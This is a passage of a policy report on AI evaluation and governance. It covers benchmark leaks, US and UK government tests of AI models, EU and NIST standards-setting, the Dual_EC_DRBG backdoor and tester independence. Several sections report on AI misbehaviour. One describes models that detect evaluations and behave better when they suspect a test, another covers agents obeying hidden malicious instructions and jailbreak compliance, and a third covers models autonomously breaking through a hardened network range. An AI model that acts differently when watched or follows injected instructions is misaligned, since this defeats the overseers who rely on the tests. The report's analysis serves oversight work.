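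None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and Besiroglu said the company had verbally agreed not to. But an agreement not to train on a test doesn't stop a developer from benefiting from it in other ways. If the developer tries several versions of a model on the same problems and releases the one that does best, its score will be somewhat too high, because part of its lead is luck.

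The holdout set was a sensible but limited fix. A model that can solve a quarter of such problems could, by chance, score anywhere between about 13% and 37% on a set of 50. Epoch could therefore detect whether o3 had memorised most of the other answers, but probably not whether it had a five-point advantage. Epoch also promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part. The funding is now easy to find, since Our World in Data notes beside its FrontierMath chart that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and that OpenAI's models are among those tested. Only 12 of the problems are public.

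### Leaked questions and suspicious models

Test questions can leak without bad faith, because people post them online and developers train models on enormous quantities of web text. Suppose a model can solve 20 of 50 tasks on its own but has picked up the answers to ten more. It scores 60% instead of 40%. The interval around that score doesn't account for this error, since it covers only the chance variation in which tasks the testers chose. Adding more leaked tasks would narrow the interval without correcting the score. On a test of dangerous abilities, a leak can also make the score too low, because a developer that knows the questions could train its model to refuse those requests and little else.

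Fresh or hidden questions help with leaks, but a model can still notice that it is being tested without having seen the questions before, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. In one case, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

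Whether a model knows it is being tested matters a lot for tests of behaviour, but hardly at all for a mathematics exam, where the model still has to find the answer. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. If it is suspicious during half of its tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 5%. Tests could also overstate misbehaviour, since a model might attack a simulated company more freely if it has worked out that the company isn't real. This could have happened in the British simulations used to test GPT-6 Astra, although nothing published shows that it explains the results.

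Testers can make scenarios more realistic. They can also report separately the runs in which a model writes that something looks staged, but this misses any suspicions the model doesn't write down.

### American tests of Chinese models

Trump's AI Action Plan directs the US centre, which also has the job of promoting American AI, to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models.

CAISI's first such evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on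 when they ran on that DeepSeek model as when they ran on the American ones. Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates".

The jailbreak gap is too large to be sampling error, but other parts of the evaluation are easier to criticise. The centre counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives but reported no equivalent count for US government narratives, so the results could not show which models are more politically neutral overall. The claim that DeepSeek costs more rested on a comparison with one American model. Some of the benchmarks, which the centre had built with universities and other federal agencies, were private, so DeepSeek could not check them.

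The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 was more careful. The centre committed to its benchmarks before it had results, and gave all the models comparable tools and token budgets. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to check that it had set the model up properly. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts the model about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months.

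The centre reached that figure using item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. In this method, each model has an ability and each task has a difficulty. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and better odds on easier tasks. The centre estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On its scale, a model that scores 200 points higher than another has three times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, give or take 28, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 12 times the odds.

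The choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement with DeepSeek. On a public test of software repairs, DeepSeek solved 74% and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, a hidden software test that the centre built, they scored 44% and 78%. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model, fell about as far as DeepSeek, from 73% to 41%, so DeepSeek's drop does not necessarily mean that it had trained on the public test. PortBench may be harder and better at separating strong models from middling ones. Outsiders will not be able to judge until the centre publishes the description of the test that it has promised.

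A single figure for the lag also combines very different results. DeepSeek slightly outscored Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but did far worse on hacking, where the centre estimated its score from a subset of the tasks. The five subject areas counted equally, and different weights would give a different number of months. To its credit, the centre also reported that DeepSeek was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, although this did not support the secretary's slogan.

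The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found the best open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on hacking, down from six to ten. The institute cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would repeat the more recent jumps by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The British and American figures measure different things, so they are only a rough check on each other, but both put the gap at a matter of months.

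The two bodies also worked together on an evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports an overall score of 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models that the article calls "unnamed". Readers cannot repeat the comparison without knowing which models were averaged.

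Some American politicians have the opposite complaint, that such tests may be too lenient. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. This is possible, and the centre has found one difference that depends on language. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the Moonshot model agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English, so a test only in English would have missed most of the problem.

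### Joint tests by several governments

If no single government can be neutral about its own companies, several governments could test AI systems together. A network of public testing bodies has existed since 2024, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, including the US, the UK, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. The network was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but its current name refers to measurement and science.

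One of its exercises tested whether safeguards work outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the exercise, which covered languages ranging from French and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili. The members put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. An AI model scored the replies and human annotators checked them. Few governments could have done this alone, because reliable scoring needs people who can recognise a dangerous or insulting reply in each language.

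But the members did not share control equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classes Kenya's part as "extractive collaboration". Singapore led the exercise, tested the models on its own platform and built the scoring tools. The members discussed the categories of harm, and Kenya annotated the Kiswahili replies and wrote the analysis of them. Kenya did not choose the models or repeat the test, and the records show no right to do so. If Singapore had made a mistake in the set-up, Kenya would have had trouble finding it.

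A third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Sharing the work this way lets members catch each other's errors. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, not including the United States. So far these exercises have mostly improved methods, and no public account links one to a change to a release.

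### Zero Energy

The hacking test that GPT-6.2 Astra passed in all 12 runs used a cyber range (a simulated network that a model has to attack from beginning to end) called Zero Energy. The Last Ones, an earlier range from Britain's AI Security Institute, contained a planted route in. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could have been anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The institute disclosed that it had run some comparison models fewer times at the largest token budget.

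The institute spent five months building the Zero Energy range and did not plant a route through it. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build the range, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its security design. The model started on a networked computer without a login for the company's systems and had to recover the scrambled password of the research division's chief administrator account (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The scoring leaves little room for dispute because a run either recovers that password or doesn't.

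GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs. An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run, and counting it as a failure would lower the success rate to 92%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Headlines about a network compromised in five hours were based on the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs.

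Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%. A bigger limitation is that all twelve runs attacked the same network, Zero Energy. The results show that the model can reliably break into that network, but they are much weaker evidence of how many others it could break into. To estimate that, the institute would need to test the model on more ranges instead of repeating runs on this one.

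A misconfigured router also let the models disguise their connections as internal and reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models in effect started with a foothold inside the network. The result is therefore strong evidence about moving through a hardened network but weak evidence about breaking into one from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

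Automated security software was running on the network, but no person or AI system watched for alarms and responded, so the test could not show whether the models would avoid detection. The median run lasted 15 hours, which would have given a competent security team plenty of time to notice something. The testers had also switched off one Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, and unlike most companies' networks, this one had no cloud services or real users.

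Some of the test's limits may instead have led it to understate what the models can do. The institute called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, larger budgets or a human helper might have made the models more effective, and GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time. Both Astra models solved the range every time, so it can now separate them only by speed and cost. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) still supports the fairly firm conclusion that, without human help, the models found routes through a hardened network that its builders had not put there.

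OpenAI and the institute divided control of this test unusually well. OpenAI had written the definition of its "Critical" level of cyber risk, which includes devising and carrying out a new attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. The institute chose the target, ran the test and concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating. Constantin reported that the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published its rating on 17 November, but the public record doesn't show whether the test influenced the rating.

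### A benchmark that outsiders cannot see

The "covered frontier model" label depends on a classified benchmark. Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register, directs officials to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no guarantee of learning how its own model performed.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. The most realistic hacking test may use unrepaired flaws in real software, or intelligence about how foreign states attack, and publishing either would help attackers. Secrecy also makes it harder to train a model for the test. A developer that knew the tasks and the threshold could tune a model to score just below the threshold.

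However, outsiders can assess the tests described above largely because the testers published so much about them, including the router fault in Zero Energy, the uneven runs on The Last Ones and the part that PortBench played in DeepSeek's result. A similar router fault in a classified range could push a model over the threshold, and its developer might never find out why. The threshold could also change from one model to the next, by accident or to suit a favoured company. The National Security Agency, which makes the final decision, also has its own uses for a model that is good at breaking into networks. That is a reason to want someone else to check, though it is not evidence that the agency would cheat.

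Officials could keep the tasks secret and still publish the number of tasks, the attempts and token budget allowed, and how they treat a score whose interval includes the threshold. Before the first test, they could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the tasks and the threshold, a short code that reveals nothing about the files but changes if anyone alters them. Outside scientists with security clearance could later confirm that nobody had changed the threshold. They could also run the secret benchmark on models that have been through public ranges and investigate any large disagreement. The order neither requires nor forbids any of this.

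## How technical standards are written and who writes them

A technical standard for AI might specify how testers choose the tasks in a benchmark or which records a developer keeps. A standard isn't legally binding by itself, but buyers can require it in their contracts, and legislators sometimes give companies a legal benefit for following it. The people who draft the standard can then settle questions that the legislators left open.

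The EU's AI Act relies heavily on that kind of legal benefit. The European Commission asks private organisations to write "harmonised standards", and a company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", so authorities assume it meets the matching legal requirement. A company may comply in another way, but then it has to show that it meets the requirement. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a dispute over building materials, that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Before the AI Act, they mostly covered matters such as how easily a toy catches fire. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) cites two academics who found that the Act is the first law to use harmonised standards for fundamental rights.

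### From request to use

EN 18286 was the first standard to complete this process for the AI Act. It covers quality management, the internal procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors its AI. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in workplaces, schools and critical infrastructure.

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, for standards on ten topics. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, assigned quality management to one of its working groups. Experts join such a group through a national body, such as Germany's DIN, but usually speak for themselves or their employers. A convenor judges when they have reached consensus, meaning that nobody with an important interest still objects on a substantial issue.

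The draft then goes to a public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment, even without belonging to a standards body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) page lists 20 April 2026 as the deadline for Germans to comment on EN 18286. The working group deals with the comments, and the national bodies vote. The vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, and CEN and CENELEC published the standard in July.

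After publication, the standard brought no legal benefit until the Commission had checked it against the Act and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, nearly three and a half years after the original request. If the European Parliament or a member state formally objects, the Commission may still restrict or withdraw the listing.

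The rest of the work is late. Euronews (2025) reported that standards due in August 2025 had slipped to 2026. The EU has since postponed the main duties for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up the work. Small groups of already active experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the final vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments on a draft that skips the vote are left for the next version. A standard could therefore be published with a serious error that someone had pointed out during the enquiry. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned that the measures could undermine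 consensus. EN 18286 apparently didn't skip the final vote, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) listing shows a formal approval vote.

### Openness, balance, replies and appeals

Most standards bodies have rules to stop one interest from controlling the text. These rules let any affected party take part, aim to balance the interests on the committee, require drafters to consider comments, and let a losing side appeal to somebody outside the committee. Under the rules of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards bodies, no single interest category should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that votes on safety standards, or a majority of the seats on a committee that votes on other standards.

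European law is vaguer, requiring standards organisations to encourage and facilitate the representation of small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups, but it doesn't limit industry representation. The rules also keep working documents inside the participating bodies, so an outsider who comments on a draft can't see how the comment was debated. Published replies would show whether the drafters had an answer to an objection or ignored it. Two cryptography standards show how much that can matter.

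### AES and Dual_EC_DRBG

In 1997, NIST set out to replace the US government's standard cipher, the Data Encryption Standard. IBM had designed it with secret advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), and many cryptographers suspected that the agency had weakened it, so NIST had good reason to be careful. It held an open competition for the replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and required designers to explain their choices. It accepted 15 designs from companies and universities in several countries, and the teams tried to break each other's ciphers over three public conferences. NIST narrowed the field to five, and in October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, over finalists that included entries from two American companies, IBM and RSA. It published a long report explaining its choice. The US government approved AES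 for classified information in 2003, and the cipher now protects much of the world's internet traffic.

In 2006 NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG, a method written by the NSA for generating the random numbers that software uses to make encryption keys. The method keeps a secret number *s* and uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on a type of curve where multiplying a point by a number is easy but recovering the number from the result is infeasible. At each step it outputs most of *sQ* and calculates its next secret number from *sP*. An outsider who sees *sQ* can't recover *s*. But if whoever chose the points set *P* equal to *dQ* and kept *d*, they can multiply *sQ* by *d* to get *d(sQ)* = *s(dQ)* = *sP*. They can then calculate the next secret number and predict all later output. The method withholds 16 bits of each *sQ*, but that leaves only about 65,000 possibilities to try.

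Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. NIST did not advise against using the method until September 2013, after The New York Times reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had become the standard's sole editor. The public evidence that the agency kept *d* is strong but circumstantial, because nobody has published it. The weakness was dangerous whatever the agency intended. In 2015 the network equipment company Juniper disclosed that intruders had tampered with its software, and researchers found that the intruders had replaced the *Q* in its version of the generator with one of their own.

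NIST invited public comments on both AES and Dual_EC_DRBG, and the NSA advised on both. But in the AES competition, NIST judged other people's designs, and the rival teams had good reason to expose each other's flaws. For Dual_EC_DRBG, the NSA, which also breaks codes, wrote the text, there was no competing team, and nobody had to show where the point *Q* came from. Emails that later became public show that John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked about its origin in 2004. A colleague on the drafting committee replied that the NSA had rejected a safer way of choosing the point and had not let him discuss it publicly. Outside researchers had also found a measurable bias in the generator's output before NIST published the standard. The comment process brought in useful criticism, but no rule required anyone to resolve it before publication.

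In 2014 a panel of outside experts advised NIST to build up its own cryptographic staff so that it could disagree with the NSA. The same advice applies to any standards body that receives drafts from an interested party.

### NIST's guidance on AI

NIST staff wrote the agency's best-known AI guidance, the AI Risk Management Framework, after Congress asked for it. They spent about 18 months holding workshops and releasing public drafts, and more than 240 organisations contributed before the framework was published in January 2023. Taxpayers paid for the drafting and anyone could comment for free, although a company with a policy department could spare the time more easily than a small charity. NIST posted the comments but did not answer each one, so it is hard to tell which changes came from which contributor.

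The US centre's draft advice on preventing misuse of powerful models has a clearer public record. The centre published the first draft in July 2024 and received comments from more than 70 experts. A second draft in January 2025 put more weight on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. This suited developers of open models, who often argue that their models add little risk, but it is also a sensible way to measure risk. In early 2026 the centre published draft practices for automated benchmark tests.

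NIST decides what its guidance contains, so a small group of companies can't outvote everyone else, but elected officials can change it. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, without a committee vote. NIST has also begun writing "zero drafts", which it prepares with public input and then gives to private standards bodies to develop. This gives people who can't spend years in committee meetings some influence over the initial text. As of December 2026, the American guidance is voluntary, and there is no binding standard for frontier models.

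### International and European committees

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC run a joint AI committee, SC 42, in which national standards bodies vote. Participants generally cover their own costs, which favours large companies. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory reported that a Huawei vice-president chaired the committee and that employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. The observatory found no recent count of members, but a 2004 study put industry and consultants at half of the participants in ISO's work and non-governmental organisations at 3%.

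Two counts differ on which groups make up most of JTC 21, the European committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people who appeared to be members. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society. In February 2026 the European Commission cited an internal committee survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

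Consultants could account for the whole difference between the two counts. Not counting them, corporations have 54 of the 143 people, or 38%. If the survey let consultants call themselves independents, both counts could be right. Outsiders can't check, because the survey results are on a platform that requires a login. Both counts may also be incomplete, since ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the committee at more than 300 experts.

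Membership is a poor measure of influence. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that at most five people write the standards. A company can join the national body of every country where it has an office, and one expert recalled that people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. Delegation heads must present the position their national body agreed, but they can choose what to emphasise. The observatory relied heavily on anonymous interviews for this part of its account, though the JTC 21 chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, agreed on the record that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profit groups.

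Industry lost the largest dispute, which was over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that a Microsoft employee had edited. According to one expert on both committees, big technology companies pushed for Europe to adopt it as the quality management standard. It defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act means risk to people's health, safety and rights, so a company following the standard could in principle have weighed harm to the public against its own profits. The Commission ruled it unsuitable and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead, but the dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

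Civil society was involved in that result. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, convened the working group, and the consumer group ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. But the Commission had decisive power, because it could refuse to list a standard that didn't match the law. EN 18286 still regulates procedures more than outcomes, a common weakness of management standards. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could complete every required step for reducing bias and still sell a system that discriminates.

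Corporate Europe Observatory complained about the secrecy of the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. The committee publishes no agendas, minutes or list of participants, and under its code of conduct members must not reveal who said what. The Commission answered that drafts are not yet law and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies commercially. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration, because the Commission reviews the substance of the finished standards, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

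### The EU code of practice

The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers high-risk systems, not the general-purpose models that frontier developers build. For those models, the AI Act provides for a code of practice that developers can follow to show they meet their duties. The code includes rules on reporting and outside evaluation.

Independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in a process run by the European Commission. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 submissions at the outset. The chairs and vice-chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text in July 2025. Most meetings were online, which saved participants travel costs, but they still had to find time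 to read long drafts at short notice.

Model developers had more access than the other participants. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that developers had dedicated workshops with the chairs, from which other groups were absent, and predicted that developers would do the bulk of the work. The chairs had a larger role than that prediction implied, because they kept control of the text. The rule on outside evaluation survived industry objections, with exceptions. Civil society groups had less success on discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider, and the final code leaves it out of the four risks that every developer of the most capable models must assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. Developers must still consider risks to fundamental rights when they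 look for other dangers.

For now, the code does for frontier models what harmonised standards are meant to do for high-risk systems. The Commission has endorsed it, but signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. In February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into possible discrepancies between the code and the Commission's guidelines on the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026) reports that the complainant wanted the Commission to formally adopt the code, which would give it general validity across the EU.

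### Would other rules work better?

The Commission defends industry's role mainly on the grounds that committees need people who know how AI systems work and that companies will be the standards' main users. It rejected conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups because they would exclude anyone whose employer supplies AI. This argument has some merit, because the working group on data and bias was short of knowledgeable people of any kind. In the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, the group's convenor, Davenport of the University of Bath, asked for more input and for help with ways to measure bias.

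Standards bodies need companies' knowledge, but that doesn't justify letting companies control the text. IBM and RSA contributed designs and criticism to the AES competition without choosing the winner. A disclosure rule wouldn't exclude anyone either. It could require consultants to name their clients and minutes to record participants' employers as well as their countries, which would reveal when several delegations were speaking for one company.

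A limit on industry seats would work less well alone. By Corporate Europe Observatory's figures, even the 38% of members who work directly for corporations would exceed ANSI's one-third limit for safety standards. But a company could avoid a limit by hiring consultants, and adding members who can't attend the meetings wouldn't change who writes the drafts. Any limit would have to count consultants in the same category as their clients and apply to the drafting groups as well as the full committee.

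Public money helps pay for attendance. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, but these sums cover all their standards work, of which AI is a small part. Neither organisation has a vote. Supplying text is a cheaper way to influence a draft. Shrishak explained that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, so companies that already have an internal policy can shape the draft from the start. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues risks from general-purpose AI and ways to reduce them, and is in the public domain so that drafters can copy it directly. No published record shows how much of it a committee has used, or which clauses of EN 18286 exist because of a publicly funded expert.

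Open competitions have the best record, at least in cryptography. NIST began one in 2016 for ciphers that can resist quantum computers, and in 2022 two academics broke one of the remaining candidates, SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary processor, before it could become a standard. Competitions depend on a clear test of failure and easy access for attackers. Some AI standards could meet both conditions, such as those for detecting AI-generated images, or for filters that block dangerous requests if developers opened the filters to outside attack. A competition wouldn't help a committee decide how much bias in hiring software is acceptable, because rival teams can measure bias but have no special authority to say how much of it the public should tolerate.

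## The independence of government testing bodies

A government tester will eventually get a result that embarrasses a developer, or a minister who has praised that developer. Whether the tester can report it plainly depends on arrangements such as who can dismiss its head and who sets its budget. Neither the US centre (CAISI) nor the UK's AI Security Institute has much formal protection, though the British institute has far more money and still publishes its findings.

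| | US centre (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute of its own; an office within NIST, part of the Commerce Department | No statute of its own; part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Head | The commerce secretary chooses; no fixed term | Ordinary civil service rules on appointment and dismissal; no fixed term |
| Money | About $10 million a year | About eight times as much |
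| Pay | Federal limits, just under $200,000 for most scientists | Civil service salary plus a technical allowance, up to about £145,000 in 2025 |
| Reporting line | NIST's director, then the commerce secretary; since 2026 also White House officials | The department's senior officials, then the technology secretary |
| Publication | No guaranteed right; stopped publishing its reports in 2026 | No guaranteed right; publishes regularly |

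A government can easily change a testing body that has no basis in statute. In 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US centre and shifted its priorities by announcement, without a legislative vote. UK Technology Secretary Peter Kyle had already renamed the British institute the same way. The British institute's officials have some protection. A 2010 law requires civil servants to be appointed on merit, and by convention ministers don't dismiss individual officials, though they could still close the whole institute.

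The comparison of budgets comes from the Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November 2026. If an employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. Computing may be the smaller problem, because a run against the Zero Energy network takes few resources compared with the months of work that went into building it. Stein and colleagues estimated, very roughly, that a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI, as it does for nuclear safety. A tester with too few staff has to rely on the developer to set up tests and interpret results, even if it is legally independent.

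Pay makes this worse, because leading developers offer experienced researchers several times what either government can, once shares are included. The British institute has narrowed the gap with its technical allowance, which made up more than half of the top package it advertised in 2025. Both bodies still depend on people willing to give up a lot of money, often for only a few years.

### The US centre in 2026

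In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct the centre. Burns started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the administration over military use of its models. One person told the Post that some senior White House figures had not been briefed on the choice.

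The Commerce Department gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department had chosen someone else while Burns was still going through onboarding, and that an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. But the Post's sources said the White House had intervened, and MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* relayed that it did so after realising he had worked at Anthropic. Burns's public LinkedIn profile listed that job. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration whom Slashdot also quoted, said Burns had given up valuable Anthropic shares and moved a long distance to take the government post.

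Chris Fall replaced him. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and later worked at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Just before taking over the centre, he advised the deputy secretary of commerce (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He therefore came from inside the department and had no obvious tie to a developer.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. Quartz (2026) reported that nobody gave a reason. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, although in April the department had presented him as the next director without mentioning a short stay. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head while keeping his main job. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by 8 November.

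The White House had meanwhile become more involved in the centre's daily work. On 12 October Reuters relayed a report by The Information that about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. They were Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The administration now planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The Reuters report came less than two weeks after the order that led to the centre's latest name.

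The Associated Press's sources for its November account of informal reporting to a White House office were two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. No published order shows whether that account and The Information's describe the same change at different stages or whether a planned transfer became a looser arrangement.

### Interference or influence

Critics who fear political interference can point first to Burns's loss of his job. Nobody publicly accused him of poor science or of favouring his old employer. If the Post's sources are right, he lost the job because he had worked for a company that the administration was fighting. Other staff at the centre could reasonably conclude that a favourable finding about Anthropic would hurt their careers. The critics quoted by the Associated Press worried more about deference to the technology industry as a whole,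 but a tester that political leaders can pressure may be too harsh on one developer and too lenient with another.

The case for greater influence is also fairly strong. By the summer of 2026 the White House was making many of the decisions that test results ought to inform, including the request to limit GPT-5.6. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described Lutnick negotiating abroad over access to advanced models while Fall held technical meetings in Washington. The centre's results had to pass through NIST and the Commerce Department before they reached the White House, and might easily arrive too late. A White House official told The Information that the move was made because of coordination problems with the department. Some people told the Associated Press that the centre's budget might also grow.

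Both readings could be right, since a shorter reporting line lets results and instructions pass more quickly between the centre and its superiors. No altered finding has come to light, but that would be more reassuring if the centre still published its reports, because outsiders can't notice changes to reports they never see.

The informal arrangement seems worse than either a full transfer or a clear separation. Kratsios and Cairncross hold posts that require Senate confirmation, so Congress has some influence over them, and a formal transfer would at least make them answerable for the centre's work. Under the informal arrangement, it is hard to tell who may instruct the staff or whether an instruction broke a rule.

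(OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That is an odd request from a company hoping for a weak tester, though a developer might also prefer a well-funded voluntary tester to a regulator.)

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation provides the best-documented case of a government agency relying too much on the company it oversees. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft, but for decades it has let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees had this role. Boeing selected and paid them, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

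Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 had delegated 79 of 91. These plans set out how the company would show that the aircraft met the safety rules. Late in development, Boeing increased the maximum distance that MCAS, an automated flight-control system, could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. According to the inspector general, the agency's engineers didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. A panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions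 had already concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about the system to assess it independently.

A House of Representatives committee published the findings of its 18-month investigation in September 2020. It found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and that the pilot had considered the outcome catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in that role, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure.

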